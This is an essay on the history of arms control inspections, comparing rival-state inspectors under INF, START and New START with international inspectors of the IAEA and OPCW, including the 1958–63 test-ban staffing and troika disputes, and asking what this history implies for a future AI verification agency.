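# Rival Inspectors or International Inspectors: What Great Powers Have Accepted, and What It Means for an AI Agency

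## Two ways to staff an inspection

In an arms control inspection, foreign officials visit a site where a state keeps or makes something that a treaty restricts, to check whether the state is complying. Under some treaties, each party sends its own officials, usually military officers, to inspect the other side's bases. Other treaties assign inspections to an international organisation with staff from many countries. The United States and Russia have accepted both arrangements but treated them differently.

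On 1 July 1988 Colonel Vyacheslav Lebedev landed at Travis Air Force Base in California as the senior officer among 72 Soviet inspectors. They came under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, in which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Three days later, according to an official American history reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, Soviet inspectors were inspecting a cruise missile site and a Pershing II missile installation in West Germany.

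The United States let Soviet military officers inspect its missiles, but it bars some inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that checks that civil nuclear material stays out of weapons. Under the U.S. Code's *IAEA inspections and visits*, a national of any country on the State Department's list of terrorism sponsors may not enter the United States to inspect for the agency, even at a civil reactor.

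This puzzle is easy to overstate. The United States bars only the nationalities on the list and admits other IAEA inspectors. The colonel arrived very late in the Cold War, after the United States had spent some thirty years proposing on-site inspections and mostly failing to get them. The arrangement also did not last. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, note that the last nuclear arms control treaty between the United States and Russia has expired with nothing to replace it, whereas the international inspectorates are still at work. The contrast is still useful because anyone who wants an international agency to verify rules on frontier AI, meaning the most capable AI models, has to decide whose inspectors would carry out the inspections.

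### What an inspector checks

Inspections nearly always start from a declaration, in which a state lists what it has and where. Inspectors then visit some of the listed places to check the entries. The Soviet teams of 1988 brought tape measures, scales and Polaroid cameras, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Head Home After Viewing Missile Facilities* quotes an American officer describing their first round of visits as "basically to count and record". In sixty days, the two sides' inspectors recorded 7,681 missiles, launchers and other items covered by the treaty.

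Checking that a list is correct is a different job from checking that it is complete. Counting the missiles in a declared shed does not reveal an undeclared shed in the next valley. The IAEA learned this from Iraq, which ran a clandestine weapons programme while inspectors, until 1991, concentrated in practice on declared material at declared sites elsewhere. The agency's members responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives the IAEA more information and wider access.

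Mayhew and colleagues see a basic divide between the regimes. Arms control inspectors mainly confirm declared numbers, types and locations, while IAEA inspectors must also check whether a state has left anything out. Some arms treaties also allowed visits to suspect sites, so the divide is not absolute. But an inspector looking for omissions needs to go where the host did not plan to take him, and the host may resist that whether the inspector works for a rival state or an international agency.

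### Who sends the inspector, and who judges

Rival inspectors, such as Lebedev, are officials of one treaty party who inspect the other party on their own government's behalf. Lebedev's American counterparts worked for the On-Site Inspection Agency, which the Department of Defense set up in January 1988. *On-Site Inspections Under the INF Treaty* (Harahan, 1993) records that an Army general ran the agency and that the Director of the FBI chose its deputy director for counterintelligence. Washington evidently expected Soviet inspectors to gather intelligence on more than missiles. In an interview that the Federation of American Scientists reproduces, the general who headed the Soviet inspectorate described his people as mainly missile specialists and senior officers.

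Inspection reports stayed between the two governments. At the end of an INF inspection, the team chief wrote a factual report, the senior inspector and the senior host signed it, and each side kept a copy. The inspection protocol, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, allowed inspectors to disclose what they had learned only with the permission of the government that sent them, and the inspected state had no say. Each government decided for itself whether the other was complying. A joint commission met to discuss doubts, but it had no neutral judge. When each side accused the other of violations, the commission could not settle the dispute, and the treaty collapsed in 2019.

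The inspected state could remove an inspector who misbehaved without anyone's agreement. It notified the other side, which had to strike him from its list immediately and take him out of the country. Retaliation was a cruder sanction and needed no treaty clause. Each side had its own officers waiting to visit the other's bases, so it could respond to obstruction or spying by doing the same.

Secretariat inspectors are staff of an international organisation, drawn from many countries, who inspect on behalf of all its members. The IAEA employs such inspectors, as does the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993. Under the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, recruiters look first for competence and integrity and then for as wide a geographical spread as possible. Staff may not take instructions from any government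 or disclose industrial secrets or other confidential information they learn on the job.

Under Article XII of the IAEA Statute, inspectors report non-compliance to the Director General, who passes the report to the Board of Governors. Each member state on the Board has one vote, and a simple majority decides most questions. A state can therefore lose a vote about its own conduct, and some of the votes against it may come from governments that have no comparable facilities to open to inspectors. The agency can also notify the UN Security Council.

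States have a harder time retaliating against international inspectors than against a rival's. An OPCW inspector doesn't work for any national government, so if one oversteps, the inspected state has no counterpart to punish. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, the state consults the OPCW's Director-General to determine whether an abuse has occurred and, if it has, to prevent another. The state can also remove that inspector from its accepted list, but it cannot send its own inspectors to the inspector's home country in return.

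### The common tools

Both kinds of inspection rely on much the same equipment and procedures, and the differences in detail are informative.

In a procedure called designation, the inspecting side proposes inspectors by name and the inspected state accepts or refuses them. The OPCW sends each member the names, nationalities and ranks of its proposed inspectors. A member has thirty days after acknowledging the list to refuse anyone on it, without giving a reason, and anyone it doesn't refuse in that time is accepted. It may also object later to an inspector it has accepted, and that objection takes effect after thirty days. Once the OPCW has given notice of an inspection, the member may not try to remove anyone from that team. If refusals leave too few inspectors, the Director-General can take the problem to the OPCW's Executive Council.

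The INF Treaty also let each side reject proposed inspectors. The Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START) of 1991, which cut the two powers' long-range nuclear forces, was stricter. A state could object to a listed inspector only on narrow grounds, such as a criminal indictment, according to the clause reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists. On paper, Russia therefore had more freedom to refuse an OPCW inspector than an American inspector under START.

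An escort is an official of the inspected state who accompanies inspectors throughout their visit. Escorts watch the inspectors and also help them. At RAF Molesworth, an American cruise missile base in Britain, an American escort helped a Soviet inspector with a measurement. INF escorts had wide control over where inspectors travelled. OPCW inspectors must accept escorts if the inspected state asks, but the escorts may not slow them down.

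Some things on a site are secret and have nothing to do with the treaty. Managed access rules let the inspected state shroud, remove or limit the view of sensitive items while still showing compliance. Under the INF rules, for example, if a container was too small to hold a treaty missile, inspectors could look at the outside and measure it but not open it.

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of a suspected site, requested by one member state against another. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, OPCW staff carry out these inspections. Officers from rival states were making them earlier under the Stockholm Document of 1986, an agreement on large military exercises among the United States, the Soviet Union and 33 European nations. A team of four officers could inspect an exercise, and the host had no right to refuse. Harahan counts only five such inspections in 1987, the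 first full year, partly because the agreement capped how many a state could make against members of the opposing alliance.

National technical means are a state's own satellites, sensors and other remote collection used to check a treaty. Chayes (2006), in *Security in an Age of Anxiety*, describes how the two sides in the Cold War opened the roofs of their missile silos as a satellite passed over, so that the other could see the missiles inside. The term is a euphemism for a branch of espionage, and negotiators kept it vague. *Technology and politics*, a chapter from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, points out that none of the US–Soviet treaties of the 1970s that used the phrase defined it. In practice, too, checking a treaty overlapped with spying. Radio data from a missile's test flight helped an eavesdropper work out how much weight the missile could throw, which the SALT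 II treaty limited. The same data helped show how accurate the missile was, which war planners badly wanted to know even though the treaty did not limit it.

An inspection adds less to what a government knows if it has satellites. An American officer at a Soviet missile base was adding detail to pictures his government already had. Chayes notes that international organisations generally cannot afford satellites and have to buy time on other people's. A visit may reveal much more new information to them and to their members without satellites, so a host might reasonably worry more about them than about a rival that has satellites.

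### Three possible sources of unease

Suppose that great powers really are warier of secretariat inspectors than of each other's officers. Why would they be?

A hostile nationality cannot in itself disqualify an inspector, although the American terrorism-list bar, which depends only on nationality, seems to suggest otherwise. The INF Treaty required inspectors to be citizens of the country that sent them. Whether the host knows whom the inspector serves may matter more. The Americans who received Colonel Lebedev in California knew he served the Soviet Union. An IAEA inspector from a hostile country is supposed to serve only the agency, and the host has to decide whether to believe it.

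The difference may lie in where the information goes. Soviet inspectors reported to Moscow, a single, predictable government that already knew how to build missiles and warheads. An international secretariat has staff from many countries, some of which have no nuclear weapons and might like help making them. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation ran a workshop for 25 diplomats, military experts and policymakers who might one day negotiate inspection rules. Mayhew and colleagues report that the participants struggled over what a nuclear-armed state would show to another nuclear-armed state and what it would show to a non-nuclear state or an international organisation, though they expected the answers to differ. Inspections that could reveal warhead designs also raise a legal concern, because a leak to a non-nuclear state could contravene the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

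Another possible objection is that the organisation itself is biased. Chayes, a former Under Secretary of the US Air Force, writes that reliance on international bodies raised doubts about their objectivity and competence and became a separate cause of distrust. A rival is far more biased, but everyone discounts a rival's accusations, while a finding by an international board carries weight with third parties. The United States and Russia are partly protected from the effects of such a finding because each can veto action by the Security Council. The record on competence is mixed. Iraq fooled the IAEA before 1991, but Chayes observes that UN inspectors were closer to the truth about Iraq in 2003 than American intelligence was.

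These explanations predict different restrictions. A state that fears certain nationalities will refuse inspectors from those countries. A state that fears leaks will admit the inspectors but dispute their access to samples, photographs and data, and one that fears bias will try to keep control of the verdict. States may well do several of these at once, which will make the causes hard to distinguish.

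### Missiles, reactors and chemical plants

The inspectors were examining different things, so simply counting which states admitted which inspectors would be misleading. INF and START inspectors mostly counted the vehicles that carry weapons, such as missiles. The treaties dealt with nuclear warheads only indirectly, through counting rules. Missiles are large and easy to count, and inspectors can identify one with a tape measure without learning much about how it works. The INF Treaty had a further advantage because it abolished a whole class of missiles. Mayhew and colleagues suggest that complete elimination may be easier to verify than a limit, because states have less left to protect.

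The IAEA mostly checks civil nuclear material, where secrecy is largely about keeping a plant's process design from competitors. That is a milder problem than protecting weapon secrets. The OPCW verifies the destruction of chemical weapon stocks and also inspects ordinary chemical companies. The UK energy department, DESNZ, tells British firms in its guidance that most declared industrial sites are eligible for a visit. A company that has never made a weapon can still have trade secrets to protect, and inspectors can't tell by measuring its reactors whether they are making pesticide or a chemical weapon.

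So the raw comparison can err in either direction. Letting a rival count missiles from the outside may have been a small concession, even though opening a missile base to a rival sounds like a far larger one than opening a power station to the IAEA. A fair test would have both kinds of inspector examine the same object. The closest example is the work the United States and Russia did with the IAEA between 1996 and 2002 on ways for the agency to verify plutonium from their weapons programmes.

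## The nuclear test-ban talks of 1958–1963 and the search for neutral inspectors

On 31 October 1958 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union opened talks in Geneva on a treaty to end nuclear weapon tests. They soon disagreed about who would check compliance. The Western governments wanted inspectors employed by an international secretariat. The Soviet Union wanted each country to staff its own monitoring stations, with a few officials from the other side observing. The two sides were proposing different inspectors for the same job, which rarely happened in later treaties. No inspector was ever sent out under either plan, so the only evidence is what governments said they would accept, and some of that was posturing.

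The Soviet Union had resisted international control bodies since 1946, when the American delegate Bernard Baruch proposed a world authority over atomic energy that would be operating before the United States gave up its bombs. Andrei Gromyko answered that states should ban the bomb first and discuss controls afterwards (SIPRI, *The politics of verification*). The Soviet Union also had reason to fear being outvoted in such a body, because the Americans and British could usually win a majority in the early United Nations (Jacobson and Stein, *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, 1966).

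### Two plans for a control organisation

In the summer of 1958, scientists from both blocs met in Geneva to work out how to detect a secret nuclear test. They recommended 160 to 170 control posts on land and about ten ships, with instruments to pick up signs of an explosion such as seismic waves and radioactive debris. Underground tests were the hardest to identify, because a small underground explosion can look like an earthquake on a seismograph. Someone has to visit the site to be certain, so the treaty needed on-site inspections as well as control posts.

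Early in the talks, the three governments agreed on the main parts of an organisation. A Control Commission would direct it, with the three nuclear powers as permanent members and four other states as elected members. An Administrator would manage the posts day to day. The governments later chose Vienna as the organisation's headquarters.

They disagreed about almost everything within that framework. In the Western plan each post had a staff of 61, so the land posts alone would have employed about 10,000 people, more than twice as many as the whole UN Secretariat. Inspections would follow automatically whenever an unexplained event met set technical criteria, and no citizen of the inspected state could join the team. Jacobson and Stein observe that the inspection body could have ordered an investigation inside a superpower against that country's wishes, which no international organisation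 could then do.

The Soviet plan of 8 December 1958, which the State Department's *Telegram Supnu 121 From Geneva* gives in full, was far more modest. Each post would have a local chief and up to thirty specialists, all citizens of the host country. One or two "controllers" from the other side would seal the recording instruments, watch staff remove the data, and write any dissent into the post's report. For an on-site inspection, the inspected state would supply the technical staff, transport and equipment. No inspection could begin unless all three nuclear powers agreed.

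Semyon Tsarapkin, the chief Soviet delegate, liked to say that under this plan "you" would control "us" and "we" would control "you". This was rival inspection, thirty years before Colonel Lebedev landed in California. But the Soviet version placed two observers from the rival side in a room full of the host's employees, and the host could veto any trip outside it.

### Dividing up the posts

Western negotiators argued that a technician who suspected his own government of cheating would be torn between his country and the Control Organisation, and might well choose his country. In a memorandum of April 1961, John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser, called the Soviet terms still under discussion "tantamount to self-inspection" (the text is in the State Department's *Airgram From the Department of State to the Delegation*).

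The Soviets replied that Westerners already dominated the secretariats of the major international organisations, so international staffing would give Moscow no assurance that its own people would get jobs in which they could really check on the West. In February 1959 Tsarapkin's delegation extended the objection to posts in countries with no nuclear weapons, such as India, Sweden and Mexico. According to *Deadlock at Geneva* (The Press, 1959), the delegation asked how Russia could be sure that international staff would not falsely blacken its name, or cover up for the Americans and British if they cheated. That month a British minister told Parliament that the Western proposals had room for a considerable proportion of neutral nationals, while the Soviet ones excluded them altogether (Hansard, 1959).

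Over the next eighteen months the two positions moved much closer together. Jacobson and Stein describe the steps below, drawing on the conference records.

| Date | Proposed by | Staff of a control post |
|---|---|---|
| Late 1958 | West | 40 technical and communications staff, none from the host country; 21 support staff who could be local |
| 8 December 1958 | Soviet Union | Up to 30 specialists from the host country, with one or two foreign controllers |
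| January–March 1959 | Soviet Union | As before, but with four or five foreign controllers |
| 8 May 1959 | West | International staff, with a limited number from the host country |
| Mid-July 1959 | West | One third Soviet, one third American and British, one third from other treaty members |
| 14 December 1959 | Soviet Union | The same thirds, with the last third split equally among Western allies, Soviet allies and uncommitted countries |
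| 29 June 1960 | Britain | The same thirds, with the last third chosen to keep an equal balance between the two sides' interests |

Under the Soviet formula of December 1959, people from uncommitted countries would have made up one ninth of the staff, or three or four people in a staff of thirty, and each bloc would have had four ninths. By then the neutrals' proposed share had shrunk, and the posts under discussion were mostly places where rivals would watch each other while on an international payroll.

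The West still refused to write a fixed formula for the last third into the treaty. It argued that some countries fitted neither bloc, that alignments changed, and that the Administrator should be free to use his judgment. Tsarapkin answered that without a formula the Administrator could fill the last third with Westerners, giving them two thirds of the staff at every post. The Soviet Union also insisted that the head of each post be a citizen of the host country, while the West wanted host-country citizens barred from the job.

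The West came to accept rival inspectors for the inspection teams, which would have been more intrusive than the posts. In May 1960 it suggested that Western nationals staff the teams sent to the Soviet Union and that Soviet nationals staff those sent to the West. In October 1960 the negotiators also agreed on a mild form of designation. The Administrator would tell a state whom he planned to post on its territory, and the state could comment and insist on a replacement for anyone who abused his privileges.

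### The troika

Staffing mattered less if a government could stop the organisation from acting. In January 1959 the Soviet Union listed seven kinds of decision that would need the consent of all three nuclear powers, including sending an inspection team and accusing a state of a violation. The negotiators worked through most of this list during 1959. On inspections, the Soviet Union offered to give up its veto over individual visits if the West accepted a fixed number of visits a year. A quota still protects a secretive state, because even though the state cannot refuse a particular visit, it knows in advance how many it must accept.

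The two sides also made progress on the Administrator. Both expected him to come from an uncommitted country, and in July 1960 they agreed to give him five deputies, two from each bloc and one from an uncommitted country.

On 21 March 1961 Tsarapkin went back on this. Before the Americans and British had presented their new proposals, he attacked the idea of a single head for an international organisation. He proposed replacing the Administrator with a council of three, one member each for the Soviet bloc, the Western bloc and the neutral states, who would "act in agreement". People called it the troika, after the Russian carriage drawn by three horses.

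Tsarapkin took his examples from the Congo. UN Secretary-General Dag Hammarskjöld was running a large peacekeeping force there, and Moscow accused him of using the force against Patrice Lumumba, the prime minister Moscow supported. The Soviet Union was already demanding a troika to replace Hammarskjöld at the UN. In April the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, defended the idea to the American columnist Walter Lippmann in its best-known form, saying that there are neutral countries but no neutral men.

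Khrushchev's claim deserves a more serious answer than it usually gets. The West had conceded part of it by saying that a Soviet technician could not be trusted to report on the Soviet Union. If citizenship can bias an inspector, so can education, politics and hopes for a next job, and these could influence a Swede or an Indian too. The Administrator would also have had real discretion, for instance over whom to hire. Russia was still making similar charges decades later, against the OPCW.

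Arthur Dean, the chief American negotiator, objected to this remedy. His cable to Washington, *Supnu 1428 from Geneva, March 24*, called the troika "an absolute veto" on the working of the control system. If instruments recorded a suspicious tremor in Siberia, the Soviet member of the council could stop the investigation by refusing to send a team. The American member could do the same for a tremor in Nevada. An inspectorate that a great power could block whenever it came under suspicion would be useless against the great powers, which were the only states with tests to hide from each other. McCloy added that the same arrangement would make controls unreliable in any wider disarmament treaty.

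Dean answered the fear of bias with parity between the blocs. The West had just offered a larger Control Commission with four members from each bloc and three uncommitted ones, and the Soviet Union accepted those numbers on 7 April. Either bloc would have needed two of the three uncommitted votes for a simple majority. No member has to be neutral under this arrangement, as long as the uncommitted members don't all lean the same way every time. No single government can block an inspection.

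Dean could only guess whether Moscow meant it. He thought the Soviet Union might have made an impossible demand so that the Americans would walk out and take the blame, or might simply have felt awkward about accepting a single administrator in Geneva while attacking one in New York. Jacobson and Stein point out that preparations for the huge Soviet test series that began on 1 September 1961 must have been well under way by March, which suggests that Moscow was stalling. They also think its anger over the Congo was real. But Moscow proved flexible on the principle. After Hammarskjöld died in a plane crash that September, it agreed to a single acting head for the UN, with senior colleagues from the Soviet Union, the United States and other regions, according to a press report of the time, *Soviet ‘Troika’ Plan Dropped*.

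### Three inspections or twelve

The quota was harder to settle. In January 1959 the Americans had told the conference that new test data showed underground explosions were harder to identify than the scientists had thought. Tsarapkin accused them of using the data to justify ten times as many inspections. In May 1961 Dean proposed 12 inspections a year in the Soviet Union, plus one for every five seismic events above sixty, up to a maximum of 20. A few days later, at the Vienna summit, Khrushchev told Kennedy that more than three a year would be espionage.

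Three visits was probably just the most Khrushchev would accept, since it is hard to see why a fourth would be espionage if the third was not. But the fear of espionage had some basis. Jacobson and Stein report that one gain the CIA expected from a test ban was that it would "open up" the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union also had more to lose from foreign visitors than the United States, where newspapers already published a good deal of military information.

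After the Soviet tests, Moscow withdrew even its offer of three inspections. Its draft treaty of 28 November 1961 relied entirely on each state's own detection equipment. The State Department's *Telegram From the Delegation to the Eighteen-Nation Disarmament Committee* records that Tsarapkin objected the following March that inspectors could be spies. A British minister reminded him that Britain was ready to accept inspectors. Eight non-aligned countries then suggested using national observation posts instead of an international network. A United Nations record of the 1962 talks shows that the Soviet delegate accepted this idea as a basis for agreement and complained that the West still insisted on international posts.

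At the start of 1963 the Soviet Union returned to three inspections a year. The United States said it needed 10 to 12, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Towards a Test Ban*, and later came down to seven, which was the closest the two sides got.

The treaty that the three governments initialled in Moscow on 25 July 1963 avoided the inspection problem. It banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, where each side could detect the other's explosions from outside, but it still allowed underground tests. It had no control posts, no inspections and no Administrator. It could probably have come sooner. Senator Albert Gore had urged a halt to atmospheric tests in November 1958, arguing that existing national systems could detect them, and Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a similar ban without international controls in September 1961, which Khrushchev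 rejected.

### What sank the wider ban

Staffing looks like a secondary cause. Jacobson and Stein conclude that by mid-1960 disputes over the Control Organisation were not the main obstacle to a treaty, and the table above supports this. The two sides had started at opposite extremes but narrowed their disagreement to about a third of the staff at each post, which governments that wanted a treaty could have settled quickly.

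The Soviet limit on inspections, by contrast, hardly changed. It was three in both 1961 and 1963, although the negotiators had discussed international teams, Western teams and national posts in the meantime. If Moscow's main worry had been the bias of international officials, the Western offer of openly rival teams in 1960 should have helped, but there is little sign that it did. When the Americans planned to ask for fewer posts and visits in 1962, Time magazine remarked that the Russians would consider ten posts espionage just as much as nineteen. Soviet secrecy was the deeper problem, and the dispute over numbers was mostly about how much of it Moscow would give up.

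The Soviet troika proposal is the best evidence for the opposing view. It kept the most generous Western offer of the negotiation from being considered, and the Soviet Union justified it by saying that no official can be neutral. But if the Soviet Union was already preparing to test, it could probably have blocked the offer on other grounds.

American defence and atomic energy officials were also reluctant. They disliked the idea of a separate test ban, and may have let the talks go ahead partly because they expected them to fail. SIPRI questions how warmly the United States would have welcomed inspectors if Moscow had agreed. Still, for more than two years Washington formally proposed to let an international secretariat send inspectors, some of them Soviet, onto American soil without an American veto. That is hard to reconcile with any theory that great powers always prefer a rival's inspectors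 to international ones.

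## American and Russian inspectors under INF, START and New START

In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev's government dropped the Soviet objection to foreign inspectors, which had hampered the test-ban talks, and let in American officers. In thirty years of missile inspections, neither Washington nor Moscow gave an international secretariat any part in them.

The INF Treaty abolished one class of missile, and its inspections ran from 1988 to 2001. START limited long-range missiles and bombers from 1994 to 2009. New START followed in 2011 with lower limits and fewer kinds of inspection. START had the most elaborate inspection rules of the three, so it shows most fully what a rival's inspectors could and could not do. Its inspection protocol was 74 pages long, according to Mayhew and colleagues.

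### Who could be an inspector

START's *Protocol on Inspections and Continuous Monitoring Activities* (1991) required every inspector to be a citizen of the state that sent him, as the INF Treaty had. Each side drew its teams from a list that it gave the other in advance, limited to 200 people under the INF Treaty and 400 under START. The START list had to include each person's date and place of birth and passport number, if there was one, but not their employer.

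The host had 20 days to accept or refuse a proposed inspector. It could refuse him only if he was under indictment for a crime on its territory, had a criminal conviction, or had been expelled by the host before. It had to give everyone else a visa valid for at least two years, so it couldn't stall an inspection by delaying a visa. This mattered because teams gave as little as sixteen hours' notice.

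Either side could change its list once every 21 days, adding at most 30 inspectors each time, so replacing all 400 would take about nine months. The slow turnover gave the host's security services time to look into each new inspector.

Once in the host country, inspectors had much the same protection as diplomats. The host could not arrest or prosecute them, or read their papers. Only the government that sent an inspector could waive his immunity, and it had to do so expressly. If the host thought an inspector was abusing these privileges, the two governments consulted. If an inspector broke the inspection rules, the host could require his recall, but it had to give its reason.

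After the Soviet Union broke up, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine became parties to START alongside Russia, gave up the nuclear weapons on their soil, and kept the right to inspect American sites. All three took part in some START inspections in the United States, although Russians did most of them. The United States therefore admitted inspectors who reported to governments without nuclear weapons. This is some evidence, though fairly weak, that great powers will accept inspectors from countries that are not nuclear powers. It is weak because these three countries had recently had Soviet missiles based on their territory, and their inspectors learned little about how a warhead works.

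### A warhead inspection, hour by hour

Suppose that in the late 1990s Russia wants to count the warheads on one American missile. At least sixteen hours before its inspectors land, it sends the United States a notice giving their names, the airport, their arrival time, and the time when they will announce their destination. The notice doesn't name the base, but the Americans can narrow down the possibilities because each site is assigned to one of only two or three U.S. airports of entry.

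If the team enters through the San Francisco entry point on its own aircraft, it lands at Travis Air Force Base, where Colonel Lebedev landed in 1988. The team has at most ten inspectors, in civilian clothes, and at least two of them must speak English. American escorts meet the plane. One or two Russian diplomats may also meet it, but they can stay with the team only while it is at the airport.

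The escorts then go through the team's equipment. An escort can impound any device he thinks could do something unrelated to the inspection. The team leader may object. If they still disagree, they write down their views in a joint document, each keeps a copy, and the device goes into a store that neither side can open alone.

Between four and 24 hours after landing, the team leader hands over the name and coordinates of the base in writing. Within an hour, the base must stop its crews from opening any closed silo door and from starting to remove or fit the front section of a missile, which holds the warheads. The Americans have nine hours to get the team there.

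At the base, the escorts have an hour for safety briefings and other preliminaries. They give the team leader a diagram showing every silo, and he picks one. Until then nobody at the base knows which missile the Russians will choose, and the freeze stops anyone from changing its load. The escorts must take the team to the silo within eight hours. If the escorts say the silo is empty, the team leader picks another, and he may send up to four inspectors to check that the first is empty. If the inspectors find a missile there, the team may inspect that missile as well.

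Inspectors may speak to the base's personnel only through the escorts and may use only equipment from an agreed list. An inspector and an escort sign for each measurement on the spot. A length or weight within three percent of the declared figure counts as a match. If inspectors can't explain an object or building, they may ask an escort to take two instant photographs of it, one for each side.

Afterwards the team leader usually has two hours to write a factual report in Russian, with an unofficial English translation and the photographs attached. If an escort thinks an inspector broke the rules and they can't settle it on site, the escort can add a complaint to the report and the team leader can add a reply. The inspectors can complain about the escorts in the same way. As under the INF Treaty, both sides sign the report, and nobody rules on who was right. The team then leaves the country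 within 24 hours or goes on to another site that belongs to the same airport.

These rules also removed one incentive to obstruct, because a host couldn't use up the other side's annual inspection quota by doing so. If the host delivered a team late, or broke off a warhead inspection for safety reasons, the team leader could cancel the inspection without it counting toward the quota.

### What the host could keep covered

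Mayhew and colleagues contrast most treaties, which let a state do whatever the text doesn't forbid, with inspection protocols, in which "everything not explicitly allowed is banned". They attribute this strictness to reciprocity. Each side must grant the other whatever access it demands for itself, so both have a reason to ask for less.

START applied this principle through measurements. An inspector looking for hidden missiles could examine a shed, crate or vehicle only if it was big enough to hold one, which START defined as at least 97 percent of the missile's listed size in every dimension. If the missile was 20 metres long, for example, a 19-metre crate was off limits. The roads between separate parts of a base were also off limits, as were the buildings where railway missile bases stored their warheads.

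The inspecting side supplied the cameras, but the host's escorts operated them. Inspectors could ask for a photograph of something only if a question had come up about it.

Warheads needed the most care because their size and shape can reveal something about their design. During START warhead inspections, the host could cover them, as long as inspectors could still see that the missile carried no more warheads than the treaty assigned to its type. Under New START, inspectors could look into bomb bays and at the front sections of missiles, but the weapons themselves were still covered (Anderson and McDonald, 2017, *Deter and Downsize*).

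START also allowed "suspect-site inspections", which were narrower than the name suggests. They covered only sites that the two sides had listed in advance, or that later met set criteria, such as new factories making missiles above a certain size. Each one counted against the inspecting side's yearly quota for routine visits. If the Americans suspected that Russia had hidden missiles in an unlisted warehouse, START gave them no right to inspect it.

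Each side learned a good deal about the other's weapons. Inspectors got a marked-up plan of the base, saw how many missiles and launchers it held, and could read the serial numbers on most mobile missiles. At bomber bases they could examine the aircraft, including one nuclear-armed bomber of each type a year. Mayhew and colleagues point out that detailed, current data about weapons helps the other side target them as well as count them. Both governments presumably considered that risk before agreeing. They seem to have accepted that the other side would learn where a weapon was and what it looked like from outside, but not how it worked.

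### Intelligence officers on the teams

Both governments had to expect that some of the other side's inspectors would be gathering intelligence. According to Harahan, several of the American inspection agency's first inspectors and escorts had been military attachés in the Soviet Union, and its first director had been the US Army's attaché there. Part of an attaché's job is to report on the host country's armed forces, so Washington could hardly have objected on principle if Moscow sent people with similar careers.

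START gave the host only limited power to keep out intelligence officers. The treaty barred anyone the host had expelled. Governments commonly expel diplomats they catch spying, so this ban would have excluded officers the host had already exposed, but not those it merely suspected. The host had more freedom with the monitors who lived beside missile factories for long periods, since it could reject any of them as simply unacceptable.

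The host couldn't exclude inspectors on suspicion, so it had to control what they did. Escorts decided how and where inspectors travelled. Inspectors called their embassy on telephones the host provided, and the host examined their equipment at the airport to catch anything that could also serve another purpose. If an inspector had to leave in an emergency, the host could search his bags but not his papers.

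This approach worked fairly well because Russian officers reported to Moscow whether they came from the missile forces or military intelligence, so the host could assume that Moscow would learn everything they saw.

### How many inspections

Inspections under the INF Treaty began on 1 July 1988. In the first sixty days, the United States carried out 133 inspections of Soviet sites and the Soviet Union carried out 31 of American ones. The United States carried out more because each side could inspect all of the other's declared sites, and the Soviet Union had more of them. By the end of May 1991, the United States had carried out 421 inspections and the Soviet Union 207, and inspectors had watched the two sides destroy 2,692 missiles, 1,846 of them Soviet.

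The treaties then limited each side to a yearly number of short-notice inspections.

| | INF | START | New START |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspections under way | 1988–2001 | 1995–2009 | 2011–2020 |
| Yearly quota for each side | 20 for three years, 15 for the next five, 10 for the last five | 15 to check declared data, 10 to check warheads | 10 at bases with deployed weapons, 8 at other sites |
| Warheads | Not counted | A fixed number for each type of missile | The number actually loaded |

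START allowed no more than two inspections of either type a year at any one site, so a state couldn't concentrate all its visits on the base that worried it most. Each side carried out several hundred inspections under START. Under New START the two sides together carried out 328, all before the spring of 2020.

The negotiators of 1963 also discussed annual quotas, but could not agree on whether three or seven visits a year were enough. The Soviet Union had once called more than three espionage, but its successor, Russia, accepted up to 25 a year under START.

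### New START: fewer visits, closer counting

START expired in December 2009, and the two governments chose to write a new treaty rather than extend it. Mayhew and colleagues give cost as the main reason. Inspections are expensive and interrupt work at the bases. Harahan reports that for the INF Treaty alone, the United States expected to need up to 400 staff and more than $120 million a year.

Critics thought the treaty gave up too much verification for these savings. Smith (2020) argues in *Verification After the New START Treaty* that New START verified far less than START did. He had seen the debate from one side, as a Senate intelligence committee staffer who drafted a classified report on the treaty's verification. The committee's leading Republican, Kit Bond, opposed ratification. The Senate approved the treaty by 71 votes to 26, a much narrower margin than for earlier nuclear treaties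 with Moscow.

His main complaint is about how the treaties counted warheads. START assigned each type of missile a fixed number, based largely on how many warheads it had carried in flight tests. Fifty missiles of a type assigned ten warheads would have counted as 500 warheads, even if their owner had loaded only six on each, or 300 in all. The other side could check the total by counting the missiles, which satellites could mostly do, and multiplying. A warhead inspection only had to confirm that a missile carried no more than its assigned number.

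New START counted the warheads actually loaded on each missile. Each side reported its loadings, and on each inspection, inspectors visited a base and checked one missile against the report. Smith objects that ten such inspections a year cover only two or three percent of the force, and perhaps 20 to 30 percent over the treaty's life. He argues that a sample that size could not show whether the whole force was under the limit of 1,550 warheads.

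He is right that sampling can't prove the total, but it is more useful than he suggests. If Russia had secretly put extra warheads on one in five of its missiles, a year's ten inspections of missiles chosen at random would have had about an 89 percent chance of finding at least one of them. If it had cheated on only one missile in twenty, the chance would have been about 40 percent in the first year and over 90 percent after five years. These figures assume that Russia could not guess which missiles the Americans would choose or change the loads in time, which is why the freeze on the base is so important. Inspections on this scale were likely to catch large-scale cheating but could easily miss a few extra warheads.

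Smith's other objection, which is harder to answer, is that New START let a state test a missile with many warheads, load only one, and store the rest, ready to be put back quickly in a crisis. The treaty also dropped START's limit on spare mobile missiles and its permanent monitors at factory gates. Russia could therefore have prepared to exceed the limits without breaking any rule, and inspectors would have had no violation to report. But this is mostly a complaint about what the treaty limited, which more inspectors would not have fixed.

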